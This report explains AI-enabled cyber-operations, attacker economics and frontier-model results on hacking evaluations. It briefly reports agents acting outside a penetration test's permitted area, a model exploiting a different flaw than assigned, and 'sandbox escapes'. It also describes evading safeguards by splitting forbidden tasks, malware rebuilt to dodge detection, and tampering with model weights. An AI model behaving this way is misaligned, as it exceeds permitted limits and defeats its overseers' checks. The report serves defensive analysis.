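# AI-Enabled Cyber-Operations and the Security of AI Computing for National Security

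## How a cyber-operation works and where AI and computing power enter

A cyber-operation is an attempt to enter, spy on, steal from or disrupt a computer system without permission. Governments, criminal groups, activists and individuals all run them. For most of the history of computer networks, people studied the target, wrote the software, typed the commands and read the stolen data themselves. Artificial intelligence (AI) models can now do much of this work. These models run on specialised chips in large data centres, and the most capable models are expensive to build, so the data centres have become attractive targets for spies and saboteurs.

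### Purposes, harms and flaws

Cyber-operations differ mainly in their goals. Spies want information, and they do best when the victim never notices them. Criminals want money. In a ransomware attack, for example, a gang encrypts the victim's files and demands payment for the key. Saboteurs want to cause damage or delay, and may hide inside a network for months until the right time to act. The early steps look much the same in every case, so a defender who finds an intruder in the first week often cannot tell what the intruder wants.

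Security engineers describe the harm from a cyber-operation in terms of confidentiality, integrity and availability. A system has confidentiality if only authorized people can read its data, integrity if nobody has altered its data or programs without permission, and availability if it works when its users need it. Espionage breaches confidentiality, while sabotage attacks integrity or availability. A ransomware gang takes away availability, and it also breaches confidentiality if it steals files and threatens to publish them.

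An intruder normally needs a vulnerability to do any of this, meaning a flaw in software, hardware or configuration that lets someone do what the owner did not allow. The glossary entry *vulnerability* from NIST, the US standards agency, also covers weak security procedures and internal controls. Under that definition, a help desk that resets passwords for any caller who sounds confident has a vulnerability. The engineering association IEEE points out that a flaw causes harm only when someone has a way to reach it and the ability to exploit it.

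An exploit is code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability. The software's maker can fix the vulnerability with a patch, a corrected version that customers then have to install. A flaw the maker does not yet know about has no patch and is called a zero-day. Zero-days are scarce. Finding one can take months of expert research, according to *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study of which parts of an attack require the most resources. An N-day is a publicly known vulnerability that usually has a patch but can still be exploited on systems whose owners have not updated. N-days are much easier to obtain, partly because a careful reader can work out from the patch where the flaw was. They persist because updating is disruptive. A factory, for example, may have to stop a production line to install a patch.

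### One intrusion, stage by stage

Suppose a foreign intelligence service wants the designs of a new pump for water utilities. This example is invented, but the stages of the operation are standard. *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, 2011), a paper by analysts at the defence contractor Lockheed Martin, describes a seven-step "kill chain" that runs from studying the target to acting on the objective. Most later accounts are based on it or resemble it. MITRE's *ATT&CK Matrix for Enterprise*, the catalogue that many defenders use today, divides the same process into 14 attacker goals.

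**Choosing the target** means turning a ministry's request, such as one for better pumps, into the name of a company and a list of documents worth stealing. This takes more knowledge of the industry than of computers. The best public account of how a state staffed such work before AI is *APT1* (2013), a report by the US security firm Mandiant on a group it identified as a unit of the Chinese military. Mandiant judged that the group needed industry experts to translate requests into instructions for the operators.

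**Reconnaissance.** The service now learns who works at the pump company, who writes to whom, and what software the company runs. Hutchins and colleagues describe people searching conference proceedings and mailing lists for addresses and relationships. The work isn't difficult, but there is a lot of it, and it requires knowing the target's language, so Mandiant's list of necessary staff includes linguists and researchers who work from public sources.

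**First access.** An engineer at the company receives an email about a conference she attended. She opens the attachment, which installs a backdoor, a program that lets the intruders send commands to her machine remotely. The intruders could instead use a stolen password or a flaw in an internet-facing server, or come through a person, supplier or program the company trusts. In its 2026 findings, the security company CrowdStrike stresses suppliers, software developers, legitimate programs and employees as routes in, according to Security Management's *Artificial Intelligence Is the Weapon and the Target, CrowdStrike Report Finds*.

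This stage used to require two skills, programming and the ability to write a message that a stranger would believe and then handle any reply. Mandiant counted 42 families of backdoors that it believed the group had built for itself, and the code showed signs of steady revision over years. When one recipient of an email replied that he was not sure it was genuine, someone in the group wrote back "It's legit" within 20 minutes.

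**Gaining privileges.** The engineer's account can open her own files and not much else. The intruders want an administrator's rights, and they usually get them by collecting passwords, or the scrambled forms in which computers store them, from the machines they already control. Tools for this were free to download long before AI, but it cost money to employ someone who knew which tool suited the machine and could make sense of the result when the tool failed.

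**Moving between machines.** From the engineer's laptop, the intruders move to a file server, and from there to the system that holds the designs. They are hard to spot because they log in with real passwords and use the same remote-control functions as the company's own administrators. Every network is laid out differently, so someone has to explore, decide what to try, and back out of dead ends. Hutchins and colleagues wrote of intruders with "hands on the keyboard". For years this was the hardest part of an intrusion to automate, because scripts could run a fixed list of commands but could not choose the next one.

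**Collecting the data.** The design system holds perhaps a million files. Someone who can read engineering drawings and the language they use has to pick out the few thousand files that matter. The operators then bundle and compress them.

**Exfiltration or disruption.** Exfiltration means moving the stolen data out of the victim's system. The intruders send it in pieces, disguised as ordinary traffic, and other staff pass it on to whoever asked for it. Spies tend to keep their access afterwards. Mandiant found that the group kept its access to a victim for 356 days on average, and in one case took 6.5 terabytes from a single organisation over ten months. A saboteur with the same access might instead wipe the servers or alter the pump's control software before it ships.

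A full operation can take an expert weeks or months of guided effort, according to *Introducing SOLVE+*, which describes how the AI-testing company Irregular scores models' hacking skills. For a service that works on many victims at once, Mandiant estimated dozens of operators and potentially hundreds, plus people to buy computers, run the building and handle the money. Mandiant inferred those numbers from the size of the group's server network, but the order of magnitude is plausible. The amount of labour required also explains why, for a long time, mostly states and a few well-run gangs carried out long, careful intrusions.

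Hutchins and colleagues saw an advantage for defenders in the chain, because stopping any one step stops the intrusion. Even an intruder with a zero-day may fail if the rest of the attempt reuses a backdoor or server that the defender already recognises. Intruders do reuse tools and servers, because building everything afresh each time costs too much, but that is an economic assumption, and it weakens if new tools become cheap to write.

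### Models, agents and offensive frameworks

An AI model of the kind discussed here is a very large network of simple processing nodes. The strength of each connection between nodes is a number called a weight. During training, software feeds the network enormous amounts of text and other material and adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, the first and most computationally intensive phase of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Training produces a file of weights, and anyone who has that file can run the model for a tiny fraction of what it cost to develop.

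Running a trained model to produce answers or actions is called inference. Customers can get access to a model in two ways. Some developers keep the weights on their own computers and let customers send requests through an application programming interface (API). The developer then sees the requests and can refuse them or close the account. This control is imperfect because a request to test a server for flaws looks the same whether it comes from the owner's security team or from a thief. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also notes that users can sometimes get past safeguards by splitting a forbidden task into smaller steps. Other developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Users run these open-weight models on their own machines, where the developer cannot see how they are used. Their safeguards are easier to remove, and nobody can recall a model once its weights are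 published.

Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another to copy its abilities, lies between the two. It requires only ordinary access to the stronger model, such as through an API, and not access to its weights. Some researchers have transferred considerable skill with as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation alone cannot produce a model better than the best that already exists, but it shortens the time before others have something similar.

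A model on its own only produces output, usually text. It becomes an agent when software lets it act. The software runs in a loop, and the one Rodriguez and colleagues built for their tests is typical. A controlling program gives the model a goal and a description of its surroundings. The model writes a command, the program runs it on a real machine and returns the output, and the model uses that output to write the next command. The loop continues until the agent reaches the goal or its step limit. Agents matter so much for the middle stages of an intrusion because they can choose each command based on the result of the last one, which used to require a person at the keyboard.

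An offensive framework is a loop of this kind adapted for attack. It connects the model to hacking tools, records what the operation has found so far, and divides the work among several agents. Booz Allen, a US consultancy that sells cyber defences, calls this an "attack harness" in *The Offensive Frontier* (2026). The company argues that the framework keeps the model on task, helps it recover from failure, and lets a less expert person run the whole operation, but does not make the model smarter. Not all frameworks are criminal products. PentestGPT, one of the systems Rodriguez and colleagues list, began as a research tool for penetration testing, which means breaking into systems with the owner's consent to find their weak points.

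Attackers can use AI at any stage of the pump operation. Rodriguez and colleagues sorted more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in attacks, and their examples range from early to late stages: researching a target's staff and known flaws, making fraudulent emails more persuasive, helping with malicious scripts, and picking sensitive documents out of a large store. More recently, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has reported attackers using AI in the later, more complex stages and to link stages together. MITRE's catalogue now includes "Artificial Intelligence" as a category among the capabilities that attackers obtain, alongside ordinary tools, as its entry on the *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign* shows.

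### Computing power as a means and as a target

Compute means the chips, servers and data centres used to train and run AI models. It matters to an attacker first because AI agents use it to do their work. Models read and write in tokens, which are fragments of words, and the number of tokens a task uses is a fair measure of its compute. The UK government's AI Security Institute found in *More compute, more capability* that the number of tokens needed rises roughly in step with the time a skilled person would take. An agent uses thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work, and billions for a week's work. The institute has checked this only for hacking and software tasks, and individual tasks vary widely around the trend.

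An intelligence service that wants to target a hundred companies at once needs fewer operators than before, but it also needs enough AI tokens. It can use them on one long attempt, in which the model explores and corrects its own mistakes, or on many short attempts, of which one may succeed. It can buy the tokens through an API, where the provider may notice the operation. If it has the chips and a good enough open-weight model, it can run the model itself and avoid being noticed by a provider.

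Computing power can also be the target of an attack. The intruders who sought pump designs could attack an AI developer through the same stages. They might have three aims there, one for each of the three properties of a secure system.

Attackers may want to steal the model's weights, which is a breach of confidentiality. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills one terabyte, less than a sixth of the data that Mandiant saw taken from a single victim. The developer cannot keep the weights only in isolated storage, because they have to be in the memory of working machines whenever the model answers a customer. After a theft, the developer still has its model and may not notice that it was copied, while the thief can run the copy without supervision. As with an open-weight release, the developer cannot recall the copy.

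Attackers may want to tamper with a model, which is a breach of integrity. Someone who can alter the weights, the training data or the software around the model can change how it behaves for everyone who uses it. A model that writes code could put a particular flaw in its programs and otherwise work normally. Tampering is useful to the attacker only while it stays hidden, and it is hard to rule out by inspection because nobody can read a trillion weights and tell how the model will behave.

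Attackers may instead want to stop the model from running, which is an attack on availability. They could wipe the storage, damage the chips, or cut the power or cooling. The victim knows at once, and can recover if it has spare machines and an intact copy of the weights. For a company, this may mean a week of disruption. It is more serious for an army or a hospital that depends on the model, or for defenders who are using it to fight off another attack.

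A site can be strong against one of these threats and weak against another. RAND's security levels, which run from SL1 to SL5 according to how capable an attacker the site can withstand, are best known as a measure of protection against theft. Some precautions reduce one risk but increase another. Keeping a second copy of the weights in another city protects against fire or sabotage, but it also gives a thief a second place to steal them from.

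## How AI lowers the cost of an attack

AI makes an intrusion like the one at the pump company cheaper. How much this matters depends on the attacker's other expenses and on whether the potential gain was ever large enough to justify the effort.

### When an attack pays

Researchers often treat a criminal attacker as a business that compares expected income with cost. *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026) gives a simple version, in which an attack pays when its benefit, multiplied by the chance that the defender fails to block it, exceeds its cost. As attacks get cheaper, defenders have to stop a larger share of them to make attacking unprofitable. If an attack costs half of what it would bring in if it succeeded, defenders have to stop half of all attempts, and if the cost falls to a tenth, they have to stop nine in ten.

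Splitting the cost into parts shows where AI comes in. An attack on one target pays when

p·V > F/n + w·h + m + r

Here p is the chance of success and V is what the attacker gains from it. F is the fixed cost of tools such as exploits and backdoors, spread over n targets. People paid an hourly wage w spend h hours on each target, and the attacker pays m in fees for running AI models. The expected penalty r is the chance of arrest, sanctions or retaliation multiplied by the damage these would do to the attacker.

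The formula fits attackers who want money. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) describes a state preparing to disrupt an enemy's systems as "nearly cost-insensitive", and nobody can put a dollar value on most stolen secrets. But even a rich intelligence service has a limited number of trained operators, so h still matters.

### What AI does to each term

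AI most directly affects the cost of labour, w·h. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), which models the economics of attackers and defenders who both invest in AI, describes the change as a move from economies of skill to economies of scale in compute. A gang can rent the computing power for a hundred more agents in an afternoon, but it can't hire a hundred more experts that quickly. The wage may also fall if a less skilled person can supervise the agents.

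AI also lowers fixed costs. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) points out that an exploit for a program with 10,000 users costs less than one for a program with 10 million users, but not a thousand times less. This is why attackers have mostly ignored obscure software. In an invented example, if the exploit for the popular program costs $1 million and the one for the obscure program costs $50,000, the attacker pays 10 cents per potential victim for the first and $5 for the second. If a model can find an easy flaw in the obscure program for $500, the cost drops to 5 cents per potential victim, and obscurity no longer protects its users. Attackers also have to replace their tools as defenders learn to recognise them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage group whose agents automatically rebuilt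 its malware whenever a security product detected it, which makes replacing a tool much cheaper.

Against these savings, the attacker has a new cost, m, which is tiny for short tasks. The research prototype in *Ransomware 3.0* (2025) used 23,000 tokens per attack run, which cost about 70 cents at the GPT-5 prices of the time. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compared security agents under a cap of 80 cents per attempt and found that the benefit of extra spending varied widely between models. Most models stopped improving after about 50 calls, while DeepSeek v4 Flash was still solving new tasks after 800.

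Long operations can be expensive, because a week of skilled work takes an agent billions of tokens. A billion tokens cost $500 at an assumed average price of 50 cents per million, and $5,000 at $5 per million. The higher figure is two months' pay for someone who earns $30,000 a year, so for a gang in a low-wage country, an expensive model may cost more than the people it replaces. Some attackers avoid paying by stealing API keys, the codes used to bill a customer's account for model use. Anthropic found that one attacker had used a victim's key for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations.

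AI's effect on p, the chance that an attack succeeds, is less certain. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) treats this chance as the result of spending by both attackers and defenders, and predicts that AI will make each additional dollar of attack spending raise it by more. The prediction rests on assumptions about how defenders respond as much as on assumptions about the models, since defenders can buy the same models.

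AI barely changes V, because a company has the same amount of money to hand over whether a machine or a person breaks in. But AI can help the attacker collect a larger share of it. Carlini and colleagues tested this on half a million emails from the energy company Enron. A conventional scanning tool found slightly more than 300 passwords, and almost a third of its hits were false. A language model found over 600, with fewer than 5 percent false hits, and could also identify an executive's affair that a blackmailer might use. The conventional scan cost $1.50, while the cheapest models cost $60 to $100. Even at 2025 prices, the model was worth the extra money to anyone who valued a password at more than 40 cents.

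The attacker still has to turn the proceeds into usable money. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) reviews earlier measurements of the spam trade, in which a handful of banks processed the vast majority of purchases. Spammers could cheaply and easily replace accounts, servers and web traffic, but not the banks willing to take the payments. Cash-out channels have to pass identity checks and satisfy regulators, and a better AI model does not create more of them.

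AI also has little effect on r. Suppose each attempt carries a one in a thousand chance of a prison sentence that the attacker would pay $500,000 to avoid. Then r is $500 per attempt, however little work the attempt takes. Someone who makes 200 attempts a year has an 18 percent chance of going to prison. With AI, the same person might make 1,000 attempts a year, which would raise the chance to 63 percent. In practice, many ransomware operators live where the police leave them alone, so their r is already close to zero and AI can do little to lower it.

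### A gang of ten, with and without AI

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) gives plausible numbers for a ransomware group. It assumes a group of ten that attacks 200 organisations a year, succeeds 6.4 percent of the time and collects $165,000 per success, about a fifth of which goes to the ransomware's supplier. It also assumes that the members could each earn $30,000 a year in legitimate security work in Russia. If each member works 2,000 hours a year, the group spends 100 hours on each target at $15 an hour.

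Now suppose AI does 80 to 90 percent of that labour. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimated this share for the tactical work in one state-sponsored operation. If the total effort per target stays the same, people spend 10 to 20 hours on each target. The same ten people can then cover 1,000 to 2,000 targets a year, five to ten times as many as before. This increase is an inference from the labour share that assumes nothing else limits the attackers, and nobody has observed it in practice.

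Checking the model's work reduces the gain from automation. Suppose an attack takes 100 hours of labour per target without AI, and an agent reports 20 findings per target, some of them false. If a person needs half an hour to test each finding, checking adds 10 hours per target. At 90 percent automation, this doubles the human time from 10 hours to 20, so the group can cover five times as many targets as it could without AI, instead of ten. At 80 percent, the human time rises from 20 hours to 30, and the multiple drops from 5 to 3.3. In general, if AI does a share *a* of the original labour and checking adds a share *c*, the group can cover 1/(1 − a + c) times as many targets. With 10 hours of checking, even 99 percent automation gives a multiple of only about nine.

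Carlini and colleagues think false findings matter much less. They argue that if 10 percent of attempts fail because the model reported a flaw that doesn't exist, the attacker loses only 10 percent of the value. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) takes the same view of an attacker who wants the most profit from a large and varied pool of victims. The argument holds for attacks in which failure is obvious and does the attacker little harm. A script can test whether a password works, for example. But a person has to judge whether a supposedly secret document is already public, and a spy who needs one particular ministry's files can't move on to the next victim. The operators in the 2025 espionage campaign had to check results carefully because the model sometimes fabricated credentials.

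*Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurement of the gain so far. The researchers paired 40 penetration testers by experience and gave each tester eight hours to break into the same test network. One tester in each pair could use Claude Code, an agent program, running the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The other had no AI. Testers with AI averaged 15.3 valid findings, against 5.6 for those without, and made progress on 5.7 machines, against 2.55. AI therefore multiplied their output in a fixed time by between two and three, well short of the five to ten in the simple calculation. A stronger model might do better, but people still had to steer the agent, with 1,131 human interventions across the 20 assisted tests.

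Yu and colleagues also ran the agent once on its own. It made 22 findings, more than the average assisted tester, but never got from the outward-facing servers into the internal network. Among the human testers, 65 percent of those with AI and 15 percent of those without it reached the internal network. A tester working without AI got the highest score. The assisted group took 505 actions against machines outside the permitted area, compared with 8 by the unassisted group. A criminal has no permitted area, but stray activity of this kind gives a defender more chances to notice the intrusion.

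### When small targets start to pay

The table uses the same gang to show how automation affects victims who were previously too poor to be worth attacking. It keeps the success rate, hours and wage from above, and assumes 90 percent automation with 10 hours of checking. The tool budget ($100,000 a year), the model fee (200 million tokens at 50 cents per million) and the expected penalty are illustrative assumptions.

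| Cost per target | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tools, F/n | $500 (200 targets) | $100 (1,000 targets) |
| Labour, w·h | $1,500 (100 hours) | $300 (20 hours) |
| Model fees, m | $0 | $100 |
| Expected penalty, r | $500 | $500 |
| Total | $2,500 | $1,000 |
| Smallest V worth attacking, at p = 6.4% | about $39,000 | about $15,600 |

Suppose the gang would keep $20,000 from a successful attack on a small school. Its expected income is 6.4 percent of that, or $1,280, so it loses $1,220 per attempt without AI and makes $280 with it. AI cuts labour costs to a fifth, but the threshold falls by only 60 percent because the penalty stays the same and now makes up half the total cost. The result also depends on p. If automated attacks succeeded only 4 percent of the time, the threshold with AI would be $25,000, and attacking the school would again lose money.

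A gang may pass over a profitable target if others earn more for each hour of human work. An attack on a victim of the usual size, where the gang keeps $132,000 of the ransom, has an expected income of about $8,400. With AI, that leaves a profit of roughly $370 per hour of human work, compared with $14 for the school. A gang with plenty of large victims would leave the school alone. But if agents can handle small, weakly defended networks almost unaided, so that the school takes one hour of human attention instead of 20, it yields about $565 an hour, more than a large victim that still needs 20 hours. The danger to small organisations therefore comes mainly from attacks that need almost no human time, and from newcomers who have no large victims to attack.

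*Ransomware 3.0* predicts the same shift towards smaller victims. In *3AM Hits European Schools*, an investigation that the security company Bitdefender published in November 2026, Baciu describes ransomware attacks that fit this prediction, in which a person and an AI agent shared the work. However, criminals extorted schools long before they had agents, so the attacks show that the method exists but not that it changed the choice of victim.

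### Skill, speed, scale and new capability

Anthropic uses "uplift" to mean how much more harm an attacker does with AI than without it, and looks at speed, scale and depth. Separating four effects is useful because they change different terms of the formula and require different evidence.

Lower skill requirements let people carry out attacks they could not before, or let a gang use cheaper staff. Anthropic reports that a hacktivist with stolen API keys and several individual criminals each sustained campaigns against many victims, work that would have required many skilled operators a year earlier. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they show what is possible, not what a typical beginner can do. The study by Yu and colleagues does not settle what beginners can do either, because it compared recruited testers who already did this kind of work.

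Speed helps attackers even when it saves no money. In one of Anthropic's cases, a criminal went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. An intruder who finishes before the morning shift arrives has a higher probability of success (p) than one who needs a week. Exploiting an N-day before most owners have installed the patch also raises p.

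Scale is the number of targets an attacker can work on at once. It depends on h, and a larger scale spreads F over more targets. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which models the harm AI could add, counts extra attacks as a fraction of today's volume. It acknowledges that this may underestimate the increase, because the volume of fully autonomous attacks could depend on what AI can do rather than on how many people want to attack.

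A new capability is something the attacker could not previously afford to do at all. In the formula, it lifts p from near zero or opens a new source of V, so a study that measures only hours saved will not capture it. For example, no gang could have paid people to read every message on every infected computer in search of blackmail material. In the study by Yu and colleagues, the assisted testers together made 58 findings that no unassisted tester made. The unassisted group made 16 that the assisted group missed, including 11 serious ones, so the technology did not simply add to what people could already find.

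### Whether labour was the bottleneck

Researchers who study criminals dispute the assumption behind all of this, that attackers were short of skilled labour. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, drew on an archive of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and read 3,202 discussion threads closely. They conclude that coding "was not a rate limiting step for scale and success". Most forum criminals already used ready-made scripts, so there was little skilled work to automate. Administration, dealing with customers and getting the money out held them back instead. Beginners got little from AI tools, and experienced coders spent part of the time they saved checking the output. The researchers later added data up to July 2026. By then large numbers of forum members had taken up AI coding, but many were announcing finished projects and then complaining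 that they couldn't make money from them.

*Beyond the Hype*, an August 2026 commentary by Will Lyne and Jamie MacColl for the British defence think tank RUSI, makes a similar case about ransomware. Weak security already gives gangs an almost unlimited supply of victims, so finding more flaws won't make them much richer. When the gang Cl0p used one flaw in the file-transfer program MOVEit to take data from over a thousand organisations, it appears to have struggled to manage so many victims. Lyne and MacColl argue that ransomware grew in the late 2010s because gangs switched from targeting individuals to targeting organisations, specialised, and began to take payment in cryptocurrency.

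The objection is strong for the criminals it describes, but Hughes and colleagues deliberately left out states and serious organised crime. The group in Mandiant's *APT1* needed at least dozens of operators, so h was plainly a limit in that kind of work. Carlini and colleagues expected models to give states little help, reasoning that states already had all the resources they needed. Within months, a Chinese state-sponsored group was using Claude for most of its tactical work, which suggests that labour was worth saving for states too.

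Newer evidence on criminals comes from a Reuters survey of 16 security, technology and insurance firms about breaches in October 2026, published in Claims Journal as *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026). Most firms had seen sharp rises, many of them between 30 and 100 percent, and Cisco's caseload was more than double its average for the year. But Sophos and Huntress reported flat numbers, and Rapid7 had 41 percent more incidents with no increase in severe ones. Rapid7's pattern is what one would expect if AI mainly made marginal attacks worth trying. Still, the survey covers only one month and relies on companies that sell protection, and no one has separated the effect of AI from other causes.

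One case in the survey supports both sides. A ransomware gang had broken into an American firm, and the firm agreed to pay. According to the head of Sygnia, an Israeli security company, the gang replied that it was too busy and asked the firm to wait patiently. Breaking in had become easy enough that the gang was instead short of people to collect the money. Hughes and colleagues found that the AI agents discussed on the forums in 2026 mostly did dull administrative work. If agents also take over the bargaining, gangs will be able to handle more victims at once, though they will still need someone willing to turn the ransom into spendable money.

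## What models can do in controlled tests

Testers can directly measure how often an AI agent succeeds and what each attempt costs. They give the agent a target that they own, count how often it gets in, and add up the tokens it uses. Some targets are puzzles that need a single skill. Others are real software with a flaw, or simulated company networks in which the agent has to carry out dozens of linked steps.

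### Isolated puzzles

People who learn hacking often practise on "capture the flag" exercises, in which the player breaks into a small system to find a hidden piece of text. These exercises are convenient for testing AI because finding the text proves that the attempt worked. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a suite of 96 of them, covering skills such as finding flaws in programs, attacking websites and breaking weak encryption. It uses 70 of these for comparisons over time and sorts them by the experience a person would need. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists 18 for someone technical with little security background, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner with three to ten years in the field, and 8 for an expert with more than ten.

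In April 2026 AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had just announced, on the harder puzzles. The agent had five attempts at each puzzle and up to 50 million tokens per attempt. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a 73 percent success rate at expert level, where no model had completed a puzzle before April 2025. AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 shortly afterwards. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives expert-level scores of 71.4 percent for GPT-5.5 and 68.6 percent for Mythos Preview. The gap between the two models is smaller than the gap between AISI's two figures for Mythos Preview, so these scores don't show which is better. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) recounts that sceptics cited the near-tie against Anthropic's claims for Mythos, although it is equally consistent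 with both models being very good.

Hacking puzzles are now too easy to distinguish between the best models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September, drops the company's own puzzle set because recent models solve nearly all of it. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a Stanford warning that tests meant to last for years are "saturated in months". Evasion (avoiding detection) is an exception. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results from 22 short challenges, in which the model averaged 100 percent on both finding and exploiting flaws and simulated network attacks, but 52 percent on evasion. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 51 percent on evasion.

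### Flaws in real software

Puzzle authors write flaws they know can be exploited. Real programs are much larger, and their developers have usually added protections that make a flaw hard to exploit even after someone finds it. ExploitBench, developed by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, tests whether a model can get past such protections. It uses 41 N-days in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages.

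For each flaw, the agent receives the source code, a short description, the patch, and both the vulnerable and the repaired program. It does not have to find the flaw, and it gets no working example of an attack. An automatic grader checks 16 milestones, from reaching the faulty code to running code of the attacker's choice, which amounts to control of the program. OpenAI gave the model five attempts at each flaw and pooled the milestones, so a flaw counted as completely solved if any attempt reached full control. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent, even at its lowest reasoning setting.

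OpenAI warns that this score may be too high, because the flaws were public before the model's training ended. In one case the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different flaw in V8, and exploited that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second version of the test from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after the model's training data ends. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, an analysis on an Italian technology site, reports from OpenAI's launch tables that GPT-6 Astra's score fell from 100 to 39 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 78.5 to 11.5 percent. Recall of public flaws probably explains much of the drop, though the newer flaws may also be harder. Even so, while working on the new set, GPT-6 Astra discovered two zero-days that nobody had planted and used them in its exploits.

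Finding an unknown flaw is harder than exploiting a known one. OpenAI tested the harder task separately, on a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. The company's experts supervised for safety but could not give the model any ideas. The model had source code, ordinary research tools, web access and up to 64 sub-agents, which are copies that work on parts of the problem. In the browser, it found several zero-days (previously unknown flaws) and combined them into a working attack after 29 hours. The experts then noticed that this build lacked some of the protections in the released version, and the model needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to that version. For the operating system, the model needed less than 12 hours.

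Irregular found more limited capabilities. Its FrontierCyber suite has 226 challenges on real software and hardware, of which GPT-6 Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. The successes included zero-days in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But neither model solved any of the seven challenges in the top "Elite" class, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI also describes the browser and operating system targets in its own tests as hardened. The two testers may define the word differently, or the results may differ because OpenAI used 64 sub-agents and web access, while Irregular ran its tests without the public internet. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right because OpenAI withholds the product names to protect users who have not updated.

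Anthropic's models show similar progress. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, substantially outperforms its Claude Opus 5 on almost every cyber test it published, including ExploitBench and one based on the Firefox browser. The company says the November successor, Mythos 5.2, is even better at finding vulnerabilities (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*).

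### Simulated company networks

An exploit is only one part of an intrusion. To test the rest, AISI builds "cyber ranges", which are networks of real machines with fictional owners. The Last Ones, its best-known range, has about 20 machines in four separate sections. An attack on it takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. The agent starts with a foothold inside the network and has to explore, steal passwords, move from machine to machine, tamper with the company's system for building software and finally extract the protected data. TechInformed notes that later steps take longer and need more specialised knowledge, so an agent that reaches step 16 has done much less than half the work.

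AISI gave Mythos Preview ten attempts at this range in April, with a limit of 100 million tokens each. It was the first model to complete the whole attack, which it did in three attempts, and it averaged 22 steps per attempt. A later version of the model completed the attack in six of ten attempts. It also completed Cooling Tower, a range that includes industrial equipment, in three of ten.

The Last Ones is easier to attack than a real company in that its designers left a route for the attacker to find. AISI's newest range, Zero Energy, has no such route. It represents the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research, and experts spent five months building it with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026). AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026)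 describes how the designers worked out which threats the company would face and had the security design reviewed. An agent could get in only through a weakness the designers had missed.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models solved the range in every run they completed, without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in 11, and an unrelated technical fault stopped its twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. By comparison, the ransomware gang in the previous section spent $1,500 on labour for each target. Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026) reports that AISI had expected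 the range to remain unsolved "for a lot longer".

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out two weaknesses in the result: a set-up error gave the model a head start, and no security team was watching the network.

### The trend, and how far behind open-weight models are

AISI measures progress by a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes 80 percent of the time, measured by how long the task takes an expert. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* puts the horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 16 minutes with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, which raises the implied growth over a year from a factor of 2.8 to almost six. The research organisation METR found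 a similar doubling time, 4.2 months, for software tasks in general.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends, but AISI can't tell by how much. The suite has only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. The human times are also rough, since AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and estimated the rest. Even so, leaving out any single earlier model keeps the February estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Results on the ranges show the same rapid progress without a fitted curve. The first completed attack on a weak network with a planted route came only eight months before 12 successes in 12 attempts on a stronger network without a planted route.

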